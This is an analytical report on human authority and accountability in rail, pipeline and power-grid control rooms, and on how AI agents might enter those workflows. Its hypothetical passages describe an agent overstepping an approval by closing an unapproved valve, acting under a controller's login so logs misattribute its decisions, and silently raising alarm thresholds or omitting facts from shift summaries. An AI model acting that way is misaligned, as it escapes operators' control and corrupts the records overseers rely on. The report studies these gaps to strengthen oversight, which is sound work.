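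Engineers will keep their certificates. A 2026 final rule from FRA only reduces the information a certificate must carry and allows electronic certificates. A 31 July proposal by FRA (2026) matters more for automation. Many locomotives have energy management systems, which reduce the engineer's need to work the throttle and brakes. FRA wants railroads to switch these systems off during the skills examination held every three years and during the annual observation. An engineer who passed with the system on might not have shown that they could drive without it.

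### Braking without the engineer's consent

Positive train control can stop a train whether or not the engineer agrees. Congress required it after a freight train and a commuter train collided at Chatsworth, California, in 2008, killing 25 people. It covers 57,536 route miles, about 41 per cent of the US network. The Federal Railroad Administration requires it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into a work zone without permission, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position.

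In the version used by the large freight railroads, equipment on the locomotive works out the train's position by GPS and receives its limits by radio. A braking algorithm estimates the distance the train needs to slow down or stop, and the system applies the brakes if the engineer does not do so in time. An engineer or conductor who disables the system without permission faces a civil penalty or disqualification. An event recorder on the locomotive must store the system's warnings and any braking it imposes, so investigators can compare them with what the engineer did.

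The engineer therefore gives up authority only over whether to keep going, because positive train control can stop a train but cannot start one. An unnecessary stop causes delays and can occasionally create hazards, but it is usually much safer than an unnecessary start. An AI agent that could also clear signals or release a closed track would not have this built-in safety limit.

The system enforces the upper limit of restricted speed but may not prevent a collision below that limit. Most versions also rely on the ordinary signals to detect trains, so they can fail to detect a train that the track circuits have missed.

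The system's protection also depends on the data it receives. FRA explains that the system enforces the work zone the dispatcher put in place, even if the worker in charge intended a different one. If the worker who asked for the wrong main track had started work, the system would have protected that track while trains kept running on the one where people were working.

Responsibility for the data is split. The worker in charge is responsible for requesting the right track, the dispatcher for establishing the right protection, and the railroad for the system as a whole. Under part 236 in the eCFR, the railroad's safety plan must identify the risks from data errors, including errors in track surveys and in directives issued through computer-aided dispatching. The plan must also analyse whether human error could still let a train into a work zone. Suppliers must tell every railroad using a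 product about a safety-critical failure, even if only one railroad has reported it.

Part 236 may apply to AI agents more directly than anything in the pipeline rule. It covers any "office automation system" that affects the safety performance of positive train control, and defines such a system as one that directly or indirectly controls the active movement of trains. By inference, this would include an AI agent that set routes or issued speed restrictions on a line equipped with positive train control. A railroad also needs FRA's approval before it modifies a safety-critical element, and FRA has 45 days to decide. Replacing the agent's model could well require that approval. It is less clear whether the rule would cover an agent that only advised the dispatcher.

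If the system fails during a journey, the train may usually continue at reduced speed. An ordinary freight train on a line with block signals, for example, may travel at up to 49 mph. The engineer must report the failure as soon as it is safe and practicable.

### The European division between track and train

A single US freight railroad often employs the dispatcher, train driver and track supervisor involved in a track closure. In Europe, the infrastructure manager, which runs the track, is usually separate from the companies that run the trains. EU law makes each organisation responsible for its own part of the system. The infrastructure manager employs the signaller, who does much of what a US dispatcher does, and the train company employs the driver.

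A train driver in Europe needs a licence from the national authority, which belongs to the driver, and a certificate from the train company for particular routes and types of train. Britain kept this arrangement after it left the EU. It has no equivalent licence for signallers, so Network Rail, the main infrastructure manager, is responsible for making sure its own signallers are competent. For track work in Britain, one person is in charge of the closure and deals with the signaller, and each group of workers has a controller of site safety.

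This division means drivers obey speeds and signals supplied by a company they do not work for. Drivers are accountable for following them but usually have no part in checking the software that produces them.

### The Cambrian line: restrictions that only the screen showed

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used a pilot version of the European signalling system since 2011, which sends each train's permitted speed to a display in the cab. In October 2017 it was also supposed to send temporary speed restrictions, some of them long-standing, for the approaches to level crossings. The lower speeds gave people crossing the line enough warning of a train.

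On the evening of 19 October, the signalling computer restarted automatically and did not load the restrictions. According to Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a display screen wrongly showed them as loaded for transmission. Modern Railways reported that the signallers had no indication that anything was abnormal.

Four trains ran without the speed restrictions the next morning. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit should have been 30 km/h, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) by RAIB, the UK rail accident investigator. Nobody was hurt. A driver revealed the failure by telling the signaller that the speeds shown in the cab did not reflect the restrictions, according to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018).

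The signallers had the authority to stop trains, a duty to protect the crossings and all night to act, but they lacked accurate information. Checking the screen again would only have reassured them. The driver succeeded because they knew from outside the system what the display should have shown.

RAIB does not assign blame or liability, and its recommendations covered much more than the control room. It recommended a process defining the client's role in buying such systems, which would require the client to choose competent suppliers, document what it expected of each, and be able to trace the safety evidence throughout the project. RAIB records that Network Rail has reported completing this work. Stewart (2024) confirmed in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that the UK rail regulator, ORR, closed two other recommendations in March 2024. A company that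 bought an AI agent for its control room would need much the same evidence from the vendor, because its signallers could not produce it by watching a screen.

### Bad Aibling: the dispatcher who overrode the protection

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on near Bad Aibling in Bavaria, on a single-track line. Twelve people died, including both drivers, and 89 were injured.

The signalling equipment at Bad Aibling worked. After the dispatcher gave one train the single track, the equipment would not clear the ordinary signal for the train coming the other way. The dispatcher then used a substitute signal, which instructs a driver to pass a signal still showing stop. German railways need substitute signals because equipment sometimes fails when the line is clear. A driver who follows one also presses a button that keeps the automatic brake from intervening. The driver who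 received the substitute signal was therefore right to proceed, and the brake could not counteract the dispatcher's error.

The dispatcher noticed the mistake and made an emergency radio call, but selected the wrong function, and the call did not reach the drivers in time. The dispatcher had been playing a game on a mobile phone while on duty. In December 2016 the regional court in Traunstein sentenced the dispatcher to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide and negligent bodily harm.

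The court held the right person accountable under the four conditions for answering for an action. The dispatcher had the authority to hold either train, equipment that correctly rejected the route, enough time to ask why, and a clear duty to do so. The verdict does not settle whether one distracted person should have been able to bypass the protection alone. The dispatcher at Bad Aibling needed nobody else's agreement, whereas in the US track closure a dispatcher must get permission from someone standing beside the track before sending a train into the work zone.

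### When there is no driver

The rail industry grades automation by how much of the driver's work remains for staff on the train.

| Grade | What the equipment does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops the train if it breaks a limit | A driver drives and watches the track |
| 2 | Accelerates and brakes between stations | A driver watches the track, usually handles the doors and takes over if needed |
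| 3 | Drives with nobody in the cab | An attendant usually handles the doors and emergencies |
| 4 | Runs the train in all normal service | No staff need be on board |

Positive train control corresponds roughly to grade 1. Thameslink trains run at grade 2 through central London, and several metros run at grade 4. Rio Tinto runs driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 km from the mines.

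The division of authority changes most between grades 2 and 3. A driver at grade 2 may rarely touch the controls but still watches the track and can stop the train. At grade 3 the company must reassign that work to sensors and fences, to attendants, or to control-room operators who may each be watching many trains. Responsibility also shifts towards the engineers and managers who decided those arrangements were good enough.

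Some of a driver's work is easy to overlook because no one wrote it down as a task. On the Cambrian line, the last check on the speed data was a driver who remembered the restrictions. A driverless train would have run at the speed it received, unless the company had built an independent comparison into the system.

US freight railroads are a long way from running trains with nobody on board. FRA's rules generally require two crew members on a train, and a divided federal appeals court has upheld them, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. Urban metros with no connection to the national network fall outside parts 214 and 245, so a US city could run metro trains without crew even if freight trains on an adjacent line still needed two crew members.

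## The certified power system operator

Companies on the North American grid have the duty to act, and they must staff their control rooms with certified operators to carry it out. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards cover the bulk electric system, mainly high-voltage lines and larger power plants, but not most local distribution.

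### Who can give orders

NERC divides real-time control among three roles. A *transmission operator* runs the high-voltage lines and substations in its own area. A *balancing authority* keeps generation and demand equal. A *reliability coordinator* watches a much wider region and has authority over the other two. Despite their names, all three are organisations, and one organisation can hold several roles. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, holds all three.

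NERC's *Transmission Operations* (standard TOP-001-6) says a transmission operator or balancing authority must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions to others. IRO-001-4 places the same basic duty on reliability coordinators. Its text appears in *Normes TOP-IRO* (2017), a filing by Québec's reliability coordinator, the Coordonnateur de la fiabilité.

Suppose a storm disables one of two lines into a city and the other begins to overheat. The transmission operator can switch its own equipment to redirect the power, or instruct a power plant near the city to produce more. If the reliability coordinator sees that the extra output would overload a line in the next state, it can instruct the transmission operator to do something else.

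The transmission operator must also ensure that its system is assessed at least every 30 minutes, covering present conditions and what would happen if another line or plant failed. Under NERC's glossary, a company can obtain the assessment from its own systems or an outside service, so an AI agent could plausibly contribute. But where two calculations of an operating limit differ, the company must operate to the stricter one. This implies that if an agent calculated a higher limit than a neighbouring company did, no one would be entitled to use the agent's limit.

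NERC's *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority* (2005) required companies to document that control-room staff could cut off customers to protect the grid without asking anyone more senior. NERC later retired that standard. In *Order No. 817* (2015), FERC approved revised operating standards that it considered more precise about who is responsible for what. TOP-001-6 puts the duty to act on the company and has no matching sentence about staff authority to cut off customers.

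A grid company must authorize its system operators to approve planned outages and maintenance of its monitoring, assessment and control equipment. Federal rules gave no such right to the pipeline controller at Bellingham, whose SCADA computers stopped responding while someone else was working on them. If a grid company relied on an AI agent to monitor its lines, the operators' authority would presumably extend to approving an update that took the agent offline.

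### When the recipient may refuse

A company that receives an Operating Instruction must carry it out unless it physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it cannot comply, it must tell the issuer. If it relies on one of those requirements, it must be able to produce a copy later.

A power plant can therefore refuse to raise its output beyond what its boiler can safely bear, but not because its staff think the transmission operator has misread the situation. The obligation to follow instructions applies on ordinary days too. According to the drafting notes that Coordonnateur de la fiabilité reproduces, FERC wanted instructions to be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies".

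This makes sense because a power plant sees little of the grid beyond its own connection, and a debate during an emergency could do more harm than an imperfect instruction. But if a system operator approves an AI agent's bad recommendation and passes it on as an instruction, plant staff have grounds to stop it only if it breaches one of their own limits, so the system operator's approval is often the only check on whether the action is wise.

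### Repeating the instruction back

NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4) covers instructions given by telephone, such as a system operator telling a plant to raise unit 2 to 400 MW. The person at the plant repeats the instruction, though not necessarily word for word. The system operator confirms that the repetition is correct, or gives the instruction again if it is not. If nobody answers or the recipient does not understand, the system operator must do something else, such as calling another plant.

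FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards* approved this "three-part" communication, along with requirements for training and assessment. Each company must train its staff in the procedure before they issue their first instruction. At least once every 12 months, it must assess whether staff follow the procedure and whether the procedure works. NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification* explains that the same procedure applies in emergencies and normal operation but is enforced differently. A missed repetition in an emergency is by itself a violation, and NERC rates it as severe if cascading failures result.

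COM-002-4 requires repeat-back only for spoken instructions from one person to another, not for a written instruction to a single recipient. When a company sends an instruction to many recipients at once, it has to confirm that at least one of them received it. An operating company that replaced telephone instructions with messages drafted by an AI agent would therefore lose a check without breaking the standard. Repeating an instruction mainly catches mishearing, which matters less in writing, but it also gives both people a moment to notice that a figure such as 400 MW sounds wrong.

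### Whether software can issue an instruction

NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an "individual" at a control centre who operates or directs the operation of the bulk electric system in real time. It defines an Operating Instruction as a command "by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state of equipment. Both definitions assume that the operator is human. The second also excludes discussion of possible options, so an AI agent that only suggested to its own control room that a plant's output be raised would not be issuing an Operating Instruction.

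If the agent telephoned the plant in a synthetic voice without a system operator's approval, the call would not be an Operating Instruction on a literal reading of the term, and TOP-001-6 would not require the plant to obey it. If an operator had approved the change and the agent only relayed it, the instruction would seem to be the operator's, and the plant would have to comply. Plant staff might be unable to tell the two calls apart, and COM-002-4 does not require the caller to say whether a person approved the instruction.

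The definitions restrict an agent's orders to other companies more tightly than its use of its own company's switches, which could do just as much damage. TOP-001-6 requires the company to act but does not require a person to perform each action, such as opening a breaker on the company's network.

Automatic commands are already routine. In Texas, software recalculates how much power each plant should produce about every five minutes and sends the plants the results without a person approving each one. Market rules require the plants to follow them. A company could cite this practice to support using an AI agent that adjusts output within limits the plants have submitted, but the comparison works much less well for an agent that decides for itself which line to disconnect.

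### The person who must be at the desk

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. Certification for a reliability coordinator's staff covers eight areas, including voltage, protection and emergency operations. A transmission operator's staff need five areas and a balancing authority's need four. None of the areas specifically covers judging an automated recommendation, although someone who understands voltage is better placed to reject a bad one.

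A footnote to the standard allows people without a certificate to do the work under the "direct supervision" of a certified system operator stationed at that position. The certified operator keeps "ultimate responsibility" for how the uncertified person performs the reliability-related tasks, including mistakes such as a trainee switching the wrong line.

The footnote covers "personnel," which does not include software, so comparing an AI agent to a trainee here is only an inference, as it was under the rail rule on dispatcher pilots.

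Treating an agent like a trainee would require a certified operator to be at the position where the agent was working and to supervise it directly. An operator who learned of the agent's switching from a report the next morning could hardly meet either requirement. However, PER-003-2 does not define direct supervision, so a company could claim to comply by having one operator watch an agent that makes hundreds of decisions an hour. A trainee works at roughly the supervisor's speed, asks questions and looks worried when unsure, but an agent may do none of these things.

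To show compliance, a company gives NERC a list of its operating positions, the names and certificates of its system operators, and schedules or logs showing who worked when. An auditor could confirm from these records that a certified operator was on duty all night, but not whether that operator or an AI agent made the decisions.

### Fines for companies, and a named cybersecurity manager

NERC registers companies for the roles they perform, and its penalties are mainly against them. Under PER-003-2, a company that leaves a position without a certified operator always commits a violation of the highest severity. The certified operator's "ultimate responsibility" does not make that person liable for the fine. NERC can revoke an individual's certificate for wilful, gross or repeated misconduct, but a system operator is much less likely to lose a certificate over an honest mistake than a train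 dispatcher is under the federal rail rules.

On 26 February 2008 a Florida Power & Light engineer working on a faulty switch near Miami disabled two levels of protection on it, contrary to the company's procedures. A short circuit followed, and nearly a million customers lost power. In 2009 the company agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case with FERC and NERC. The settlement put the cost of the engineer's act on the company, which was best able to change training and field procedures. A fine of that size also gives a company a strong reason to restrict what an AI agent can disable, though it does not establish who should have stopped the agent.

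NERC's cybersecurity standards, called CIP (critical infrastructure protection), require each company to name a CIP Senior Manager, a single senior official with overall authority and responsibility for meeting the standards. At least every 15 months, the manager approves the company's cybersecurity policies and its list of the computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid. The manager may delegate some decisions where the standards allow it, but there must be a record of who received which powers.

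An AI agent with credentials to open breakers would almost certainly fall within these controls. The CIP Senior Manager would answer internally for whether the company had restricted the agent's access, assessed its vendor and managed changes to its software. The role does not cover whether the agent opened the right breaker. It resembles the role of Canada's accountable officer for pipelines but has a narrower scope, and the company still pays the fine for a violation.

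### Certification in Europe

Under Commission Regulation 2017/1485, which governs transmission system operation in the EU, an employee in charge of real-time operation may not work unsupervised in the control room without a certificate. The transmission company designs the training and its representative grants the certificate, whereas NERC sets a common examination. The EU certificate lasts at most five years before renewal, while a NERC certificate lasts three.

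European companies must train their control-room operators both on the job, under an experienced colleague, and in a control-room simulator. A company could therefore add the supervision of an AI agent to its programme, and test that skill in the simulator, without waiting for an external examination to change. A less careful company could add very little. NERC's common examination gives more assurance about basic competence but is slower to reflect the tools used in a particular control room.

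Neither system gives a certificate to software. The European wording is arguably stricter about an unattended room, because it restricts who may work there alone, while PER-003-2 requires staffing only at positions that perform listed reliability tasks. A US company might argue that an agent had taken over so many tasks that the position no longer existed, but that would be hard to win while the agent was still operating the bulk electric system.

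### August 2003: an hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The first critical failures were in Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. Its control-room staff had the authority to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but for most of the afternoon they did not know they had reason to. The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time and come from the 2004 final report of the joint US-Canadian task force on the blackout.

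| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | Trouble begins with a program that the reliability coordinator, MISO, uses to assess the grid; it does not work properly again until after 4 p.m. |
| 1:31 p.m. | A FirstEnergy power plant at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shuts down |
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails, with no warning to the control room |
| 3:05 p.m. | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects |
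| 3:32 p.m. | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:41 p.m. | A third major line disconnects after touching a tree |
| About 3:42 p.m. | Control-room and computer staff first discuss the failed alarms |
| 4:05 p.m. | The Sammis-Star line disconnects, and the failures begin to spread beyond Ohio |
| 4:13 p.m. | The cascade is essentially over |

Computer support staff learned of a server failure at 2:41 p.m. They restarted the server without telling the control room that the alarms were not working, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

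FirstEnergy's ordinary displays still showed readings from the lines to anyone who had reason to check, and neighbouring companies telephoned its operators about problems they could see. A more suspicious operator might have connected these clues sooner. But the company had trained its staff to rely on alarms, and had given them no way to tell whether a lack of alarms meant that the grid was healthy or that the alarm program had failed. The task force also faulted FirstEnergy for failing to trim its trees and to understand the weakness of its own system. All three lines were carrying less than their rated load when they failed.

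The staff had the authority and duty to act, and about an hour to do so after the first line failed, but they could not use that time because they lacked information. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout.

NERC's standard TOP-010 now requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a separate monitor that alerts their system operators when the alarm processor fails. TOP-001-6 also requires these organisations to notify the reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of planned outages of monitoring equipment, and of unplanned outages lasting 30 minutes or more.

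An AI agent that sorted alarms and displayed only the important ones could leave operators without warning of a problem, as in 2003. An empty screen might mean that nothing was wrong, that the agent had stopped, or that it was running normally and had dismissed a real alarm. A monitor like the one in TOP-010 could detect a stopped agent. A monitor that detected wrongly dismissed alarms would be much harder to build, because the software would appear to be working.

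### Load shedding decided years in advance

A system operator can order load shedding, and NERC's emergency standard, EOP-011, requires companies to plan for "operator-controlled" shedding that they can carry out fast enough to mitigate an emergency. The 2003 task force worried that staff would hesitate to use this power. It recommended protecting anyone who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, since an operator who blacks out a suburb to prevent a regional blackout may have trouble proving afterwards that the region was in danger.

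Relays can also shed load without an operator's command. When generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops below 60 Hz. Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers at preset thresholds, often starting at 59.5 or 59.3 Hz. Under NERC's standard PRC-006, planners design these schemes to cope with a generation shortfall of up to 25 per cent and must reassess the design at least every five years. Engineers choose which customers lose power first, at what frequency and after what delay.

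Texas came close to using both methods at once on 15 February 2021, as power plants failed in extreme cold. Staff at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, repeatedly ordered utilities to shed load. The frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, barely above the 59.3 Hz at which relays would have automatically disconnected the first block of load. It stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, more generators could have disconnected to prevent damage. Staff could adjust the cuts as the situation changed, with the relays as a backup if they acted too late.

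Automatic schemes respond only to the trouble their designers anticipated. Around Cleveland in 2003, voltage was sagging while frequency stayed close to normal, so frequency relays did not act, and FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme there to respond to low voltage. The blackout spread after a protective relay on the Sammis-Star line, working as its engineers had set it, treated low voltage and heavy current as a short circuit and disconnected the line.

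An investigator can compare what such a relay did with the settings that engineers approved. An AI agent that chose for itself which districts to disconnect would have no such settings, so the grid's use of relays that can black out whole districts is not a clear precedent for letting agents act alone.

### NERC and FERC on AI since 2024

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper surveyed possible uses, warned that approval could become habitual, and took the position that operators should have the final input on actions generated by AI. It created no obligations and left open how the law should allocate the risk when such an action goes wrong. "Final input" could mean anything from approving every command to being able to cancel one, and those would give the system operator very different amounts of control.

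Since then, industry descriptions have mostly continued to present AI as advising operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning systems that give its operators real-time insights and recommendations to help them decide faster. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time under the Genesis Mission programme.

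NERC and FERC have since been more active on AI's electricity use. In May 2026 a NERC working group issued *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), voluntary guidance on data centres and other very large customers that includes advice on load shedding. In July FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other computational loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

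These measures affect the control room indirectly. A large data centre can change its demand very quickly or disconnect from the grid. Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in most of Texas, warns in its *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* that this can limit operators' ability to respond in real time. Faster disturbances would strengthen the case for letting software act first, but neither NERC nor FERC appears to have followed the white paper with a binding rule on when software may do so. A grid company that wants to give an AI agent control of its breakers must still rely on standards written on the assumption that a certified person is in charge.

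## How AI agents enter control workflows

Every control action has seven steps: observe the equipment, diagnose the problem, propose a response, check it, release it, actuate it (make the equipment move) and record what happened. An AI agent can take over any of these steps without taking over the others. A certified person can therefore be in charge of a control room and still depend on software for most of what they know. When they approve a command at the release step, they are relying on all the steps before it.

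### A constructed example: the 2:10 a.m. leak alarm

In this fictional example, a pipeline carries crude oil 100 km from pumping station A to station B at 1,500 cubic metres an hour. At 2:10 a.m. the leak-detection software raises an alarm. The meter at station B shows only 1,380 cubic metres an hour arriving, 8 per cent less than station A is sending, and the pressure midway has fallen from 40 to 37 bar in five minutes. If the missing oil is escaping, the pipeline is losing two cubic metres a minute.

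The company has given an AI agent access to SCADA, the maintenance records and a leak model. The agent may draft commands, but only the controller on shift may release them. By 2:11 a.m. it has drafted commands to stop both pumps at station A, then close valve 6 at kilometre 55 and valve 7 at kilometre 70.

The controller has to use judgment because two facts make the decision harder. A technician recalibrated the flow meter at station B that afternoon, and a calibration error could explain the missing flow, though not the fall in pressure. The pressure has fallen by 7.5 per cent, less than the 10 per cent that PHMSA normally treats as a sign of a possible rupture.

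### From the first reading to the log

To *observe* the pipeline, a controller normally watches the SCADA displays and alarms. The agent reads the same data and the maintenance log within seconds. This helps most when alarms pile up. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 presentation by Kroposki from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, gives 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as a flood that AI could help with. But the agent also chooses what appears at the top of the screen. At 2:10 a.m. the controller still has the alarm and the ordinary displays, but may never learn about the recalibration unless the agent includes it.

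The agent bases its *diagnosis* partly on the leak model, a conventional calculation that compares measured flows and pressures with those predicted by physics. ERCOT lists a lack of adaptation to physical principles among the weaknesses of large language models, which is a good reason to leave the hydraulic calculations to a separate program. Kroposki's laboratory takes a similar approach with eGridGPT, a research system that combines a language model with a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real grid).

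The agent still chooses the leak model's inputs. If it treats the meter at station B as accurate, the model might place a leak at kilometre 62, which will look precise. If it disregards the meter, the model has only the pressure readings and may find no clear location. The controller sees a location and a leak rate, and would have to open the model's inputs to learn how much the result depends on one meter.

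The agent then *proposes* a single plan, although the controller could instead slow the pumps and watch the pressure for two minutes, or call station B about the meter. A controller who is given a finished draft probably has less reason to think of such options than one who has to write the plan from scratch. The draft shows every command but not the alternatives the agent passed over, unless the company requires the agent to list them.

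Somebody has to check both that the plan is safe and that it is needed. A fixed program can do much of the safety check. Closing a valve against moving oil can cause a pressure surge, so the pumps have to stop before the valves close. The program can confirm that order, compare the predicted pressures with the pipe's limits and block a plan that fails. It can't establish that there is a leak, and if it uses the same readings as the agent, it will repeat any meter error. A controller who sees that the plan has passed may assume the program also confirmed that the plan is needed.

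In this example, *release* is the moment when the controller approves the draft and the commands go out, though companies can also place the approval elsewhere. A release may require very little of the operator, as with SEA-IT, an alarm tool that Kroposki presents. The tool reads the alarms, runs simulations and shows the system operator yes-or-no questions about whether to recycle a communications link, re-run a power-flow calculation or redispatch generation. Recycling the link is meant to restore missing measurements, and re-running the calculation changes nothing on the grid, but redispatch changes how much electricity power plants produce. The operator answers each question with a single letter, and after saying yes to the two harmless ones could easily say yes to redispatch as well.

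SCADA carries the approved commands to the pumps and valves in the field. The controller sees the pumps stop and gets confirmation that the valves have closed. If the equipment works, the agent does not need to change anything. But if valve 7 sticks half open, a fixed program would halt or follow a fallback that an engineer had written. An agent with permission to finish the job might instead close valve 8 at kilometre 85. That could be the right move, but the agent would be using the controller's approval to close valve 7 to make a new decision about valve 8, which the controller never considered.

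SCADA also records each command, usually with the time and the account that sent it. If the agent works through the controller's login, the log will show that the controller stopped the pumps, even if the agent made the decision. A fuller record would include the readings the agent used, the version of its model, the command it originally drafted and any changes the controller made.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. If this one person's estimate is even roughly correct, a controller could be asked in a review to explain a decision when nobody can recover the information behind it. The agent could generate an explanation afterwards, but reviewers would still need the original readings to test it.

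### Influence without a command

An agent with no means of sending commands can still affect what happens at 2:10 a.m., sometimes by a change it made months earlier.

Alarm thresholds are the clearest case of AI agents entering control workflows. Suppose a leak alarm sounds when the flows into and out of a pipeline differ by 5 per cent. The company uses an agent to reduce false alarms, and the agent raises the threshold to 10 per cent. An 8 per cent difference now triggers no alarm, so the controller has nothing to approve. US pipeline rules require companies to verify their safety-related alarm setpoints at least once each calendar year. That interval makes sense when engineers rarely change a threshold, but an agent could change one every week.

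Some vendors already sell learned alarms. In September 2026, ControlRooms launched AI agents for chemical and energy producers that supplement fixed alarm thresholds with models of a plant's normal behaviour. The company says the agents detect problems before conventional alarms do. Adding learned alarms to fixed ones is safer than replacing the fixed ones, because a fixed alarm can still sound if the model misses a problem.

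An agent can also affect control by changing an equipment rating, which is the greatest load that a power line or transformer may safely carry. If it raises a line's rating from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes on a cool night, a current of 1,050 amperes is no longer an overload, and the system operator sees a line within its limit. The new rating may well be correct, since a line can carry more in cool air. But whoever approved the agent's method now decides how much risk to accept, and that person is probably not in the control room.

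Utilities also use AI to prioritise maintenance, according to Wilden. On the fictional pipeline, an agent might have ranked a worn motor on valve 7 fortieth out of 60 repairs. When the valve sticks during the leak, the controller's command fails even though it was correct.

Forecasts determine which power plants are ready to run. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026) reports that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is adopting an AI weather model from Google to improve its demand forecasts. Its chief financial officer said that a one-degree error can change the power it needs by about 100 MW, and that emergency purchases can cost up to $100,000 an hour. Even a careful system operator has fewer good options when they start a freezing morning 100 MW short.

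Outage plans determine which lines and plants will already be out of service when something else fails. Staff at CAISO, which manages the grid for most of California, process hundreds of outages a day and assess whether the grid can do without each piece of equipment. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes Genie, a set of AI agents that CAISO began testing in 2025. One agent extracts keywords, such as "transformer", from the notes attached to an outage request. Another searches for similar past outages, and report-writing agents draft nightly summaries for staff to review. Genie can also pick out the three most important documents from the hundreds that staff might otherwise have to search.

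An error could pass from one agent to the next. If the keyword agent misses a transformer, the search agent may retrieve the wrong past outages, and the summary may then leave out the risk. Staff still have the original request, but the tool is meant to save them some of the reading. The vendor, OATI, has its agents tested individually so that staff can validate each task, and then has them tested together. This order is sensible because only the joint tests could reveal an error that passes between agents.

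CAISO's first measure of success is whether staff spend less time reviewing outages. That time could fall because reviewers find the right document sooner or because they stop looking for others, so CAISO would also need to count missed risks.

A switching order lists, in sequence, the switches that staff must open, close or ground so that a crew can work safely on a power line. An agent that drafts the order doesn't operate the switches, but a missing step could leave the line live. Of the indirect ways an agent can affect control, this one lets the person in the control room see the most, because someone normally reads the whole order before issuing it. Crews also test a line for voltage before they touch it.

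Shift summaries may be the easiest route to overlook. If an agent wrote the evening summary and omitted the meter recalibration at station B, the night controller would not know about it when responding to the leak alarm. If the agent gave the recalibration too much prominence, the controller might dismiss the alarm, much as the Marshall controllers attributed theirs to column separation. In either case, the SCADA log would show nothing unusual, because it records commands and the agent sent none.

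### Systems in use, on trial and announced

In a survey included in NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, switching orders were the least advanced of the AI uses covered. This finding is plausible because a bad switching order can injure or kill a crew. However, the survey drew only 47 responses in an industry with more than a thousand registered companies, and the results are now two years old, so they are best treated as a historical baseline.

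Pipelines provide the nearest public example of AI-related software that operates equipment. In 2021 the US refiner Phillips 66 began a pilot of pipeBOT, from the Canadian company CruxOCM, to start up and shut down pipelines automatically. In Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Phillips 66 Selects Crux OCM for Pipeline Control Center Operations Pilot*, CruxOCM's chief executive described the product as combining the functions of several controllers with machine learning. When Phillips 66 expanded its use in 2022, CruxOCM said that a start-up or shutdown can take hundreds or thousands of manual commands, and that pipeBOT could cut the number by up to 85 per cent.

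If a start-up took 1,000 commands, an 85% cut would leave the controller entering 150. The other 850 would depend on the controller's decision to start the sequence and on how engineers had configured the software. In an undated brochure, CruxOCM promises to replace thousands of clicks with one.

In October 2026 CruxOCM (2026) announced that it and an unnamed client would present production results from closed-loop pipeline automation, covering power costs, throughput and control-room workload. "Closed-loop" normally means that software reads data from the equipment and sends the next command without a person entering it. Because the announcement comes from the vendor, it shows what CruxOCM intends and promises, not how well the product works. It also does not establish that the software is an AI agent. A program that adjusts pumps towards a target flow is much closer to conventional automation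 than to an agent that reads a maintenance log and decides whether a meter is reliable. No pipeline company appears to have announced that it allows an agent like the one in the leak example to send its own commands.

The grid systems that companies have described publicly mostly forecast, search or advise. ERCOT discusses real-time recommendations for control-room staff as a potential benefit of machine learning, but it lists only two current uses. One tool forecasts battery charge and demand from large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual market prices. The Genesis Mission funding that Larson reported is evidence of investment, but not of deployment.

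Kroposki includes automation "especially in emergency condition" among the functions of a future control room. People have the least time to check automated help in an emergency, when they need it most. For now, eGridGPT and SEA-IT are research tools. Kroposki notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards don't currently allow cloud services, so the laboratory wants its model to run on a company's own computers.

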